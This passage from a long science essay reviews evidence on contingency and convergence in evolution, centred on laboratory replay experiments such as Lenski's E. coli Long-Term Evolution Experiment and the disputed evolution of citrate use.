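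Later work on molluscs, the group that includes snails, clams and octopuses, gives some support to the idea that established species hold back new ones. Vermeij and Tracy Thomson counted 96 new traits in the group's history, according to UC Davis' *Evolution of New Physical Traits in Mollusks Has Declined*. Forty-six appeared in the first 96 million years, or about one every two million years, and the other 50 appeared over the next 444 million years, or about one every nine million. Smaller bursts of new traits followed mass extinctions, as expected if extinction removed competitors and reopened niches. However, the environment changed at the same time and may have favoured new traits for other reasons.

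Human-like intelligence is a difficult case for both sides. Only one living species has it, but Mills and colleagues suggest that humans may have driven out close relatives that were also developing it, such as the Neanderthals. Researchers still debate why the Neanderthals disappeared. Crows and octopuses use tools, so some of the abilities involved have evolved in other lineages. Neither point establishes Conway Morris's claim that human-like intelligence was inevitable, because no distant lineage is known to have evolved all of those abilities together.

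A single origin is better evidence of contingency when biologists can identify an accident that made it possible. Mammals lived alongside dinosaurs for more than 100 million years but evolved their great variety of large forms only after an asteroid impact removed most of their competitors.

### Contingent on what?

Many plant lineages have separately evolved into trees, often from small ancestors, which makes the tree form look highly convergent. All of these lineages are vascular plants, which have internal tubes that carry water and food, and vascular plants appear to have arisen only once, more than 420 million years ago. Without such tubes, a land plant has great difficulty getting water from the soil to leaves many metres above it, and mosses, which lack them, mostly stay close to the ground.

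It is therefore misleading to ask simply whether trees are convergent or contingent. They are convergent among vascular plants and contingent on there being vascular plants. In terms of probability, if trees cannot evolve without vascular plants,

P(trees) = P(vascular plants) × P(trees, given vascular plants)

The many origins of trees are evidence that the last factor is high. They provide no information about P(vascular plants), and neither does the single origin of vascular plants if the first ones quickly took over the land. Someone could therefore be confident that trees would evolve again in a replay starting 400 million years ago, but have no idea whether they would in one starting a billion years ago.

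The answer also depends on what counts as a tree. If a tree is any tall organism that competes for light, giant kelp qualifies, although it is a seaweed supported by the surrounding water. If a tree must have a trunk of true wood, palms and tree ferns are excluded, and all the remaining living trees are seed plants. Seeds are not necessary for such trees, however, because the extinct tree *Archaeopteris* had true wood and reproduced by spores. A feature that all the surviving examples share may be a requirement for the trait, or it may just be something their ancestors happened to have.

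Other famous convergences have the same structure. Sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs all inherited a backbone, while squid, which also hunt in open water but have no backbone, have a different kind of body. Conway Morris recognizes the problem when he discusses birds. Flight evolved at least twice among theropods, the two-legged dinosaurs that include birds, but this leaves open how likely theropods were to evolve. He answers with *Effigia*, an earlier reptile outside the dinosaurs that evolved a very similar body. This makes theropod-like animals look more probable, but only given reptiles of that kind, whose own probability is still unknown.

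Blount and colleagues similarly suggest that evolution may be deterministic within a group of related species and contingent across more distant ones. It is therefore useful to ask what any repeated trait is contingent on, including traits that appear in many AI systems. In nature, researchers usually have to answer this by comparing species that differ in hundreds of other ways. In experiments with bacteria, they can remove the suspected requirement, leave everything else in place, and see whether the trait still evolves.

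## Laboratory populations evolved side by side

Microbes make it practical to rerun evolution on purpose. Many bacteria go through several generations in a day, and a small flask holds millions of them. They also survive freezing, so researchers can keep ancestors alive for decades and compare them with their descendants. These experiments cover far less time than eyes or trees took to evolve, but the researchers know how many populations had the chance to evolve a trait, which biologists rarely know in nature.

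### Three experimental designs

Blount and colleagues divide the laboratory work into three designs. The simplest and most common is the parallel replay experiment, which runs several of Gould's replays at once from the same starting point. The populations are usually founded from one clone (a set of genetically identical cells).

An analytic replay experiment revives frozen ancestors from different dates in one population's history to find out when a particular outcome became more likely. Woods and colleagues used this design to study two lineages that had competed early in one population of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The lineage that eventually took over was at first less fit than its competitor, so a prediction based on fitness at that time would have been wrong. Replays from four early clones showed that it won because it was more likely to produce mutations with large benefits. The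 researchers traced this advantage to an interaction between mutations in two genes.

The outcome can also depend on the history of another species. Meyer and colleagues replayed the evolution of a virus that infects *E. coli*. In the original experiment, the virus had evolved to enter cells through a different surface protein. The replays showed that this change depended on mutations in the bacteria evolving alongside it.

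In a historical difference experiment, populations first acquire different histories, then all evolve in the same new environment. If they become more alike there, selection has overcome some of the effects of their different histories. Researchers can create these histories by letting populations evolve separately, either in identical conditions, so that only chance makes them differ, or in different environments. They can also collect wild strains, whose separate histories may be much longer than any experiment.

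### Twelve populations since 1988

Richard Lenski began the Long-Term Evolution Experiment (LTEE) in 1988 with twelve populations of *E. coli*. All descend from one clone, but six started with an extra mutation that lets them use the sugar arabinose. The mutation does not affect fitness in the experiment's flasks. It makes colonies white instead of red on a special plate, so researchers can mix two strains and count them separately. Names such as Ara+1 and Ara−3 show which version a population started with.

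*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) describes the daily routine. A researcher transfers 0.1 millilitres of each culture into 9.9 millilitres of fresh medium, where the bacteria grow until they run out of glucose. To recover from this 100-fold dilution, each population doubles about 6.6 times a day (log₂ 100), and each doubling is one generation. Every 500 generations, or 75 days, the researchers freeze a sample of each population. The bacteria reproduce only by dividing, so apart from the arabinose mutation, every genetic difference between the populations arose by mutation during the experiment.

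The experiment moved from Michigan State University to Jeffrey Barrick's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin in 2022. Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations* records that the team froze the 80,000-generation samples on 7 August 2024. Two populations were 500 and 2,500 generations behind because of past contamination. At 25 years per generation, 80,000 human generations would take two million years. *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reports that the experiment has since returned to Michigan State, where the team revived the bacteria on 10 September 2025 at 82,000 generations.

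In the fitness tests, an evolved population competes with a strain of the other colour. If the evolved bacteria double eight times while the ancestor doubles five times, their relative fitness is 8/5, or 1.6. All twelve populations have become much fitter than the ancestor. Wiser and colleagues found that two simple curves fitted the average fitness w over the first 50,000 generations well:

w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4431)

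w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

Here t is the number of generations. The first curve levels off at a fitness of about 1.70, while the second rises more and more slowly but has no upper limit. Their values at 50,000 generations are similar, 1.64 and 1.70, but their predictions for later generations differ.

Lenski and colleagues tested these predictions with more than 1,100 competitions, using samples of nine populations from 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 generations. They left out the other three because the usual fitness test no longer worked on them. The curve with a limit predicted that average fitness would rise by 1.3 per cent between 40,000 and 60,000 generations, and the curve without one predicted 3.9 per cent. It actually rose by 5.1 per cent. The populations had therefore not all reached a common maximum, even though their fitness was similar.

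However, the nine populations still differed in fitness at 60,000 generations, with a standard deviation of about 5 per cent after allowing for measurement error. The three with mutation rates roughly 100 times the original rate were the fittest. Among the five most ordinary populations, the standard deviation was only 1 to 2 per cent, but measurement error could not explain it.

Ara+1 was at least 4 per cent less fit than any other population at all three dates. It also gained less than any other population between 40,000 and 60,000 generations, although a population that has fallen behind might be expected to have more room for improvement and to catch up. Lenski and colleagues suggest that earlier mutations left it with fewer or smaller opportunities to improve. Pieces of DNA that copy themselves into new places have caused an unusual number of its mutations. These insertions tend to disrupt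 genes more than single-letter changes do, but no one has shown that they are responsible. All of these differences are small, however, compared with a shared gain of about 70 per cent. According to the website of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment, such similarity may not be surprising, because fitness combines the effects of all the underlying changes.

### From fitness down to the mutations

All twelve LTEE populations also evolved faster growth and larger cells. Beneficial mutations have accumulated in many of the same genes across some or all of the populations, but the mutations are rarely identical at the level of the nucleotide, a single letter of DNA.

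This is not very surprising, because there are usually many ways to change a gene to the same effect. A gene of 1,000 nucleotides can undergo 3,000 different single-letter changes. If 300 of these are equally likely and bring the same benefit, two populations that each acquire one of them have only a 1-in-300 chance of acquiring the same one. *Bacterial Evolution in High-Osmolarity Environments* recounts a larger experiment that found the same pattern. After about 2,000 generations at 42°C, clones from 115 *E. coli* populations had more than 1,300 mutations between them. Almost none occurred in more than one population, but many affected the same genes or groups of genes with related functions.

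An exact match sometimes occurs, but it need not mean that selection favoured the mutation. In 2024 Alexa Morton noticed red colonies in Ara+3, which should have produced only white ones. Morton reports on the experiment's website that sequencing ruled out contamination. A mutation had exactly reversed the single-letter difference between the two founding strains, a reversal no one had seen before in the LTEE. One colony among a hundred or so was red at 80,000 generations, about half were red at 80,500, and all 54 were red at 80,767. Since the mutation is neutral in the flasks, Morton infers that it spread because it happened to occur in cells that also carried a beneficial mutation.

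Half of the populations have evolved much higher mutation rates, becoming what biologists call mutators. By the entropy measure, this outcome has been as uncertain as a coin toss. It also affects a population's later evolution, because mutators accumulate far more mutations than the other populations and, as the fitness tests showed, improve somewhat faster.

Many of the populations also contain two or more lineages that have coexisted for long periods, although the founding clone contained only one type of cell. Biologists do not yet know whether the same mechanisms maintain coexistence in each population. If the mechanisms differ, these populations have each evolved a simple ecosystem that works in a different way.

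The populations differ considerably more in fitness on other foods than on glucose. Selection in the flasks acted on how each mutation affected fitness on glucose. Two mutations that were equally useful there might have opposite effects on another sugar, and nothing in the experiment would have removed either. One population has also evolved the ability to feed on citrate, another ingredient of the medium, which the other eleven still cannot do.

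Most parallel replay experiments are much shorter than the LTEE but give broadly similar results. In one of the exceptions, Collins and Bell grew five populations of algae with extra carbon dioxide and found two very different responses among them.

### The same conditions, another species

The LTEE populations began with the same genome, so they may have changed the same genes partly because they started with the same opportunities. Putting a different species in the same environment is one way to test this. *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts* (N'Guessan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test with two single-celled fungi: budding yeast, which is used in baking and brewing, and fission yeast, a distant relative. They share about 4,500 of their roughly 6,000 genes, but their lineages separated so long ago that those genes no longer occur in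 the same order.

The researchers started 15 populations of fission yeast from one laboratory strain. They lost five to contamination or pipetting errors, and the other ten survived for 10,000 generations. The populations grew in small, lidded, unshaken wells with plenty of sugar and little oxygen. The researchers diluted them 1,024-fold each day, which allowed ten generations of growth. An earlier experiment had kept budding yeast in the same conditions for the same number of generations.

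All ten fission yeast populations became fitter than their ancestor. To find out whether they had adapted in similar ways, N'Guessan and colleagues looked for genes in which a mutation had become fixed, or nearly so, in at least two populations. They found 19, more than they would expect if mutations had become fixed at the same rate in every gene. The clearest case was *pyk1*, which had such mutations in five populations. This gene codes for an enzyme that carries out one of the last steps in breaking down sugar. The mutations were mostly in DNA next to the gene and seem to have reduced its activity. The researchers think the reduced activity helped the cells rely less on oxygen.

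The populations were less alike when the researchers exposed them to hydrogen peroxide, a chemical that damages cells. Three tolerated it about as well as the ancestor did, five were more sensitive and two were much more sensitive. Mutations that helped in the wells thus made some populations more vulnerable to the chemical but not others.

In budding yeast, the mutations were mostly in other genes. The most common targets were genes for making adenine, one of the building blocks of DNA, and genes involved in mating. Genes that restrain a growth signal called Ras were also frequently mutated.

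The difference in adenine genes comes largely from the choice of laboratory strain rather than the species' long separate histories. The budding yeast strain had a defective adenine gene that caused a toxic substance to build up, and further mutations in the adenine genes could prevent this. The fission yeast strain had no such defect, but fission yeast strains with a similar defect show similar effects. The Ras result is harder to explain by the choice of strain. Fission yeast has its own version of the gene that budding yeast often disabled, but none of the ten populations acquired a fixed mutation in it.

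The comparison is also uneven, because the budding yeast experiment included 43 populations with a single set of chromosomes, like the fission yeast, and others with two sets. It identified 189 genes with mutations in at least six populations. Ten populations of fission yeast may have been too few to reveal a target of selection that mutates only occasionally in that species.

Fission yeast also improved less than budding yeast, even though it began with much lower fitness. In most such experiments, less fit populations improve faster. N'Guessan and colleagues propose that budding yeast had more ways to adapt because its ancestors had more experience of life without oxygen. This is plausible, but with only two species, the researchers cannot separate the effect of this history from the effects of the species' many other differences.

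However, the *E. coli* gene *pykF*, which makes the same kind of enzyme as *pyk1*, has also mutated repeatedly in the LTEE. Bacteria and yeasts are far more distantly related than the two yeasts are to each other, so a gene can remain a common target of selection across such a large evolutionary distance.

### Whether later selection erases history

Travisano and colleagues (1995) designed the first historical difference experiment that explicitly measured the effect of history. They took one clone from each LTEE population after 2,000 generations and used it to start three new populations, making 36 in all. These evolved for 1,000 generations in the usual medium with maltose in place of glucose. The twelve clones had adapted to glucose separately, and at first they differed greatly in how well they grew on maltose.

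The design makes it possible to measure adaptation, chance and history separately. Adaptation is the change in the average fitness of all 36 populations. Chance is the variation among the three populations that descend from the same clone, since they began with the same history. History shows up as differences among the averages of the twelve trios. Those averages would vary a little even if history had no effect, because each is based on only three populations. Leaving aside measurement error, the variance due to history is therefore

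V_history = V_averages − V_chance / 3

Suppose the twelve averages have a variance of 0.010 and the variance within trios is 0.006. Chance alone would give the averages a variance of 0.002, so the remaining 0.008 would be due to history. Comparing this last value at the beginning and end of the maltose phase shows how much selection has reduced the effect of history.

The populations started with different fitness on maltose, but selection rapidly removed most of the difference. Travisano and colleagues also measured cell size, which is only weakly connected with fitness, and found that history and chance affected it more than they affected fitness.

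However, these clones had spent only 2,000 generations apart, and in identical conditions. Several later experiments also found that fitness converged in a new environment, although traces of history often remained in the genes. In one, researchers crossed two very different strains of budding yeast and founded new populations from 230 of the offspring. Later adaptation largely erased the differences among them, with some subtle exceptions.

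In other cases history had a lasting effect. Burch and Chao found that two closely related forms of a virus differed markedly in how much further they could adapt. Moore and Woods grew *E. coli* strains from different host animals in a low-glucose medium. The strains adapted at different rates, and differences in how well they grew at first did not explain this.

Plucain, Suau and colleagues (2016), in *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*, tested how past environments affect later evolution. They kept four *E. coli* populations in each of four environments for 1,000 generations, with acetate, glycerol, gluconate or glucose as food. All sixteen populations then spent another 1,000 generations in the same new environment. Their final fitness depended on their earlier environment. For example, populations from acetate and gluconate were about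 equally fit when they entered the new environment, but those from acetate ended up fitter.

The genes showed the opposite pattern. During the first phase, the genes that mutated repeatedly differed from one environment to another. During the second, Plucain and colleagues found no connection between a population's past environment and the genes that mutated. This is an exception to the usual rule that populations differ least in fitness and most in their genes. One possible explanation is that changes to the same gene had different effects in populations that already carried different mutations. But the result is based on only 31 new mutations, and only five genes or gene groups changed in more than one clone during the second phase, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of history on the genes.

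A single early change can also limit later evolution, depending on the environment. In *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment*, Patton, Meraz and colleagues (2025) deleted the *E. coli* gene *fimA*, which makes the main component of tiny fibres that help cells stick together in a film. They then evolved 24 populations for 215 generations, half with the gene and half without it. Half of each group lived in well-shaken flasks and the rest in tubes, where there is more oxygen near the surface and a film can help bacteria live there.

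The deletion helped at first. The fibres take energy to make, and the ancestor without *fimA* out-competed the normal one in both flasks and tubes. After 215 generations, however, the populations without the gene in tubes had an average fitness of only 1.04 relative to their own ancestor, while the other three groups had averages between 1.29 and 1.40. The normal populations had also overtaken the ancestor without *fimA*, so the result in tubes was not poor simply because that ancestor had less room to improve.

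*E. coli* has other sets of genes for surface fibres, most of which are inactive in the laboratory. A mutation that switched on one of these sets might have restored the film, but none of the twelve populations without *fimA* regained the ability to form one. Patton and colleagues call the deletion an evolutionary dead end, but the experiment lasted less than 1 per cent as long as the LTEE, so it cannot rule out that the bacteria would eventually have regained the ability. The deletion did little to hinder adaptation in flasks, where a film has no advantage, so its lasting effect depended on the later environment.

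### Old variation and new mutations

The bacteria in these experiments depended on new mutations to adapt, whereas fruit flies reproduce sexually and their populations already contain many gene variants that selection can make more or less common. In *Beyond fixation*, Arnold, Greenspan and colleagues (2026) used flies that had evolved for hundreds of generations on either a 10-day generation schedule, which favours early reproduction, or a 28-day one. Flies on the short schedule develop faster and die younger. The researchers switched ten populations from each schedule to the other.

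The populations that moved to the long schedule still largely had their old mortality pattern after about 12 generations. After about 51 generations, they no longer differed significantly from flies that had always lived on that schedule. Flies that moved the other way had also converged when the researchers tested them after about 143 generations. The time at which young flies form a pupa, the stage before adulthood, also converged in both directions.

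The genomes changed in much the same way. Of nearly 1.4 million variable positions in the DNA, about 600,000 changed differently in the two groups, mostly in opposite directions. By the end, Arnold and colleagues found no position at which the switched flies differed significantly from those long established on the same schedule. They counted only frequency differences of at least 0.3, so many smaller differences left by the flies' earlier evolution could have remained.

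New mutations probably contributed little, because each population had only about a thousand flies and the change took at most a few hundred generations. Instead, selection seems to have increased the frequency of old variants that had become rare. At some positions where ordinary sequencing had found only one variant, much deeper sequencing revealed others at very low frequencies. All the populations descended from the same stock, so both groups had inherited many of the same variants, and their return to a common state depended partly on these.

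Some traits in such flies converge less completely. *Parallel adaptive responses to postponed reproduction increase lifespan and immune defense* (2026) reports that selection on the age of reproduction largely overrode ancestry, but that traces of ancestry remained in a few traits, most consistently in fecundity, the number of eggs that flies produce. In earlier work, researchers switched flies from a 70-day generation to a 9-day one, and after about 160 generations the flies' early fecundity had still not fully converged with that of the comparison flies.

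Populations with different histories can converge through new mutations alone if the necessary ones are easy to come by. The bacteria on maltose converged in fitness within 1,000 generations, although each population began with a single clone and so had no old variation to draw on. The contrast between the flies and the bacteria without *fimA* fits the idea that populations need old variation to converge, but those experiments also differed in species, kind of reproduction and length.

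More variation at the start can make evolution less repeatable. *Pleiotropy increases parallel selection signatures during adaptation from standing genetic variation* (2025) examined how gene activity changed in populations founded from the same stock. Genes whose activity varied more in the ancestral population tended to change less consistently across replicates. The correlation was weak (−0.22), but simulations gave a similar result. When many combinations of variants can produce the same trait, different populations may evolve it through different combinations.

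### How divergence grows

Blount and colleagues looked for a wider pattern in 51 laboratory studies of 17 species, ranging from viruses to multicellular organisms. Thirty-five of the studies used parallel replays, five used analytic replays and fourteen used some form of historical difference experiment. Some studies used more than one design, so these figures add up to 54. The reviewers chose the studies for their variety and did no formal statistical synthesis because the experiments were too different. The survey therefore can't be used to estimate how often evolution repeats itself, but it provides some evidence about when repetition is more likely.

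Populations that started from the same ancestor tended to evolve in parallel more often than populations that started from different ones. Populations also converged less under selection if they had evolved apart for longer or in more different environments. Blount and colleagues call this conclusion tentative, but it fits their finding that, in nature, close relatives evolve in similar ways more often than distant ones.

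*Reduced Parallel Gene Expression Evolution With Increasing Genetic Divergence* (2025) tested the effect of ancestry more directly in fruit flies. It compared changes in gene activity among ten replicates from one population, then among populations of the same species from Florida, Portugal and South Africa, and finally between two species. The changes became less parallel as genetic distance increased. The researchers had to measure each level of distance in a separate experiment, although they followed the same procedure each time.

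The effects of history may also be harder to predict when lineages diverged longer ago. In *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*, Smith, Smith and colleagues distinguished long-standing differences between bacterial lineages from differences that arose through recent adaptation. Both affected how fit the populations became, but only the recent differences had predictable effects.

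Most laboratory populations have been separated for no more than a few thousand generations, and even the LTEE populations live in nearly identical flasks. The lineages that led to humans and octopuses have been separate for more than half a billion years, in very different environments. If the trend in the survey continues for lineages this far apart, they would evolve the same solution less often than the frequent repetition in laboratory experiments suggests.

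## The citrate-eating bacteria and their disputed history

The twelve LTEE populations have always grown in a medium that contains about twelve molecules of citrate, a compound found in citrus fruit, for every molecule of glucose. Their ancestor could not feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, and for more than 30,000 generations neither could any of the populations. Then one of them, Ara−3, evolved the ability. Lenski's group regards this as a case of contingency because the population's earlier mutations affected its chances of evolving the ability. Critics reply that *E. coli* can evolve the same ability within weeks, and that the design of the experiment made it look rare.

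### An unused food

The LTEE medium contains citrate by historical accident. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011), a doctoral thesis that reprints the original 2008 study by Blount, Borland and Lenski, traces the recipe to Bernard Davis. Around 1950, Davis was using penicillin to isolate mutants, and citrate made the penicillin kill more of the unwanted cells. Later laboratories adopted the medium for other purposes and left the citrate in. A trace of citrate helps *E. coli* take up iron, but the medium contains far more than the bacteria need for that.

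*E. coli* has the enzymes to break down citrate inside the cell. It also has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that carries citrate through the cell membrane, but this gene is normally active only without oxygen. The LTEE flasks contain plenty of oxygen, so the citrate stays outside the cells. The inability to use citrate when oxygen is present is so typical of *E. coli* that microbiologists use it to identify the species. Before the LTEE result, the scientific literature recorded only one spontaneous mutant that had gained this ability, which Barry Hall described in 1982.

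On 25 January 2003, Tim Cooper noticed that Ara−3 was much cloudier than the other populations, a sign that it contained more bacteria. Contamination had caused every earlier case, so the team discarded the culture and restarted the population from its frozen sample of generation 33,000. Within three weeks it was cloudy again. The researchers tested the cells and found that they carried Ara−3 mutations found in none of the other eleven populations, which ruled out contamination.

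In older frozen samples, the team found no citrate users up to generation 31,000, but at 31,500 they made up about 0.5 per cent of the population. Their share rose to 19 per cent over the next thousand generations, then fell to about 1 per cent at generation 33,000. These early citrate users barely grew on citrate, and they probably declined because another lineage was better at using glucose. Then bacteria that used citrate much better took over, and the population grew several-fold.

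A search of the other eleven populations, mostly at generation 41,500, found no citrate users among more than 3,500 clones. In *Multiple long-term, experimentally-evolved populations of Escherichia coli acquire dependence upon citrate*, Leiby, Harcombe and Marx (2012) found that three of these populations had nevertheless come to need citrate for their best growth on glucose, because it helps them obtain iron.

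### Replaying one population

By generation 30,000, each population had undergone billions of mutations in a genome of about 4.6 million letters, so every ordinary single-letter change had probably occurred many times in each population. Blount, Borland and Lenski considered two explanations for the long delay. The trait might have required an exceptionally rare mutation that could have happened in any population at any time, such as the reversal of a particular stretch of the chromosome. Or it might have required a mutation that could occur, or have its effect, only in cells that already carried certain other mutations.

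The team tested these explanations with three sets of analytic replays of Ara−3, each using clones ranging from the founder to generation 32,500. Later clones should evolve the trait more often only if earlier mutations mattered.

| Conditions | Trials | New citrate users | Generation of the clones that produced them |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTEE flasks for about 3,700 generations | 72 populations | 4 | 30,500; 31,500; 32,500 (two) |
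| Plates with citrate as the only food, for 59 days | 340 plates | 5 | 32,000 (four); 32,500 |
| Plates with citrate as the only food, for 45 days | 2,800 cultures | 8 | 20,000 (two); 27,000 (two); 31,000; 31,500; 32,000 (two) |

Citrate users evolved in 17 of the 3,212 trials, but in none of the 852 that started with the founder or with clones from the first 15,000 generations.

The researchers tested whether chance could explain this pattern by repeatedly reassigning the successes at random and counting how often they came from clones as late as the real ones. The probabilities were 0.0085, 0.0007 and 0.08 for the three experiments, and less than 0.0001 when combined. This is strong evidence that later clones had better chances, but the evidence that the change came by generation 20,000 is weaker because a single clone produced both successes from that date. Even if a clone's date made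 no difference, all 17 successes would come from generation 20,000 or later about 2 per cent of the time.

The trait rarely evolved even in the later clones. In a further test, the team grew 280 cultures from seven clones that had already produced citrate users, and only two of the cultures produced them again. That is a rate of about 6.6 × 10⁻¹³ per cell per generation, roughly 750 times lower than the usual rate for a single-letter mutation.

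The founder produced no citrate users among 8.4 × 10¹² cells. When the expected number of events is three, the chance of seeing none is e⁻³, or 5 per cent, so the founder's rate is probably below

3 / (8.4 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10⁻¹³

By these figures, the rate rose at least about twofold, though an estimate based on two successes is very imprecise. An unrelated mutation that restores the ability to use arabinose occurred at the same rate in the later clones as in the founder, so the later clones did not mutate more often in general.

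Rarity and history both contributed to the delay. The replays suggest that rarity was not the whole explanation, but they also show that the trait was extremely unlikely to appear on any given day, even in a population whose earlier mutations had made it more likely.

### Potentiation, actualization and refinement

Lenski's group divides the evolution of citrate use into three stages. Potentiation is the accumulation of earlier mutations that made the trait possible or more likely. Actualization is the mutation that first produced the trait in a weak form, and refinement is its later improvement.

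The actualizing mutation is the easiest to identify. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012) traces the trait to a duplication that left two copies of a stretch of DNA, including *citT*, end to end. A gene's activity depends on a nearby piece of DNA called a promoter, and the duplication placed one copy of *citT* next to the promoter of *rnk*, a gene that is active when oxygen is present. The bacteria could then use their existing transporter in oxygen.

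The weak trait was limited by the CitT protein, which sends out a smaller molecule, such as succinate, for each citrate molecule it brings in. Citrate has six carbon atoms and succinate has four, so the cell gains only two from each exchange. The cell also needs a supply of succinate to keep the exchange going.

The main refining mutation switched on another gene, *dctA*, whose protein carries succinate back into the cell. The cell could then reuse that succinate to bring in more citrate. Extra copies of the new *citT* arrangement also strengthened the trait.

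*Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* reports that bacteria engineered with only the *citT* duplication and the *dctA* mutation could make full use of the citrate. The potentiating mutations were therefore not needed to use citrate. They seem instead to have helped a lineage with the duplication survive long enough to acquire the *dctA* mutation.

One of them was probably a mutation in *gltA*. *E. coli* releases acetate as it grows on glucose, and the LTEE bacteria adapted to feed on this waste. Selection favored the *gltA* mutation because it helped them grow on acetate, and the mutation later happened to help the first weak citrate users avoid extinction. When researchers in Barrick's laboratory removed it from the earliest known citrate user, the *citT* duplication became very harmful.

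There was probably more than one potentiating mutation. By generation 20,000, Ara−3 had split into three lineages that coexisted for more than 10,000 generations. Clones from all three produced citrate users in the replays, but a larger proportion did so in the lineage where the trait had originally evolved. The simplest explanation is that one potentiating mutation occurred before the lineages separated and at least one more occurred in that lineage afterwards.

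### How larger gains hid the route

The replays showed that later clones were more likely to evolve the trait, but not whether the first step would have benefited earlier ones. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*. They inserted one copy of *citT*, with the *rnk* promoter, into the founder and 23 later strains that could not use citrate. They also inserted it into a strain that descended from the earliest known citrate user but had lost the duplication, to measure the benefit in the lineage where the trait had evolved. Each altered strain then competed against a nearly identical one without the active *citT* gene.

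The insertion increased the founder's fitness by about 1 per cent, which is close to the smallest difference the test can detect. It increased fitness by 2.4 per cent in the strain where the trait had succeeded. But it was harmful in 11 of the 23 other strains, and in five of those 11 it reduced fitness by more than 20 per cent. In the two badly affected strains that the researchers examined more closely, cells took much longer to start growing after each transfer to fresh medium.

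Most of the worst-affected strains belonged to side branches of the population's family tree. Leon and colleagues therefore grouped the strains that best represented the lineage leading to the citrate users.

| Strains | Effect of the first step on fitness | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Founder and two early clones | +1.7% | 0.0 to +3.3% |
| Generations 10,000 to 20,000 | −5.4% | −7.2 to −3.6% |
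| Generations 25,000 to 27,000 | +0.4% | −1.3 to +2.0% |
| From generation 29,000 | +2.4% | +1.4 to +3.4% |

The lineage initially acquired mutations that made the first step toward citrate use harmful, a condition that Leon and colleagues call anti-potentiation, and later acquired others that removed this obstacle. The harmful period is the clearest result, since the measurements give only weak evidence that the first step eventually became more beneficial than it was in the founder.

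If the first step already helped the founder slightly, its failure to spread early on needs another explanation. Leon and colleagues suggest that it was held back by competition between lineages, which cannot combine their beneficial mutations. A lineage with a 1 per cent advantage will usually disappear if another lineage gains a 5 per cent advantage at about the same time.

Such large gains were common at first and became rarer. A model that Leon and colleagues used puts the number of beneficial mutations in a typical cell at generation t at about

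n = 0.135√t

The third such mutation should therefore arrive at about generation 500, the tenth at 5,500 and the twenty-third at 29,000. Wiser and colleagues fitted a curve with no upper limit to the LTEE, and on that curve these mutations would increase fitness by about 5.3, 2.6 and 1.3 percentage points. An early citrate user with a gain of 1 or 2 per cent would have faced rivals with larger gains, but by generation 29,000 a gain of 2.4 per cent was better than most of the alternatives. Leon and colleagues reached the same conclusion using a curve fitted to Ara−3 itself.

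Natural selection cannot favour a mutation for what it may lead to later. Full use of citrate would have been a great advantage at any time, but the lineage first had to take a step that brought little or no immediate benefit.

The other lineages in a flask can also affect whether a mutation helps. Leon and colleagues therefore repeated the competition within a sample of the whole Ara−3 population from generation 31,000. The benefit was only 0.9 per cent, so the other lineages present at the time do not seem to have given the first citrate users an extra advantage.

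The other eleven populations may also have gone through a period when the first step toward eating citrate was harmful. All twelve acquired mutations in the gene *nadR*, and in Ara−3 this happened at about the time the harmful period began. Leon and colleagues suspect a connection but did not test it. No population had lost *citT* or *dctA* by generation 50,000, so the others could still evolve the ability to eat citrate.

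### An extinction that did not repeat

Replays can also suggest that an event did not depend on earlier mutations, as a later extinction in the same population shows. Cells that could not use citrate survived alongside the citrate users for more than 10,000 generations. They grew better on glucose than the citrate users did, and they evolved to feed on succinate and similar molecules that the citrate users released. They disappeared between generations 43,500 and 44,000.

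Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, expected to find that the citrate users had evolved to out-compete the cells that could not use citrate. Such an advantage would have taken hundreds of generations to spread, so it should already have been present in the last sample before those cells went extinct. The researchers ran 20 replays from that sample and 20 from generation 40,000, each for 500 generations. The cells that could not use citrate survived in all 40. They could also re-establish themselves in samples of the population from after the extinction.

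At least 1 per cent of the population had belonged to this group, which meant many thousands of cells even after each daily dilution, so ordinary fluctuations in numbers were very unlikely to have eliminated it. Turner and colleagues concluded that something had briefly disturbed the experimental conditions. If so, the extinction was an accident in Gould's sense, because nothing about the bacteria had made it likely.

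### Citrate users within weeks

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, argue that the LTEE made an easy change look difficult. They noted that Hall's mutant had appeared within weeks, and they selected directly for citrate use. In some flasks citrate was the only food. Others also contained a little glucose or glycerol, and the researchers transferred these cultures to fresh medium weekly instead of daily.

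They obtained 46 independent citrate users. The earliest appeared after 12 generations, and strong ones appeared within 100. At the LTEE's citrate concentration, the ability evolved within nine weeks in 15 of 16 flasks of K-12, another common laboratory strain of *E. coli*. It also evolved in 6 of 12 flasks of REL606, the strain from which Ara−3 descends, though only in its weak form. Five of those six flasks contained glycerol, and only one contained glucose, the food used in the LTEE.

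The genetic changes were the same kind as in Ara−3. The sequenced mutants had gained extra copies of *citT*, and in the stronger citrate users the gene had also ended up next to an active promoter. No strain without *citT* evolved the ability to use citrate. Van Hofwegen and colleagues concluded that the rarity of this ability in the LTEE was "an artifact of the experimental conditions".

Their explanation begins with the feeding schedule. Bacteria often gain extra copies of a gene by accident and easily lose them again. Extra copies of *citT* let a cell use a little citrate after the glucose has run out, but they slow its growth when glucose is available. In the LTEE, fresh glucose arrives every day, so faster-growing cells soon displace those with the extra copies. With a week between transfers, the cells have much longer to multiply on citrate, so one of them is more likely to acquire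 the promoter change.

They also blame a defect in the founding strain, REL606, which is missing five base pairs from *dcuS*, a gene that *E. coli* needs to switch on *dctA* in the normal way. K-12 has a working copy, so once it can take in citrate it can also recover the succinate, whereas REL606 needs a further mutation.

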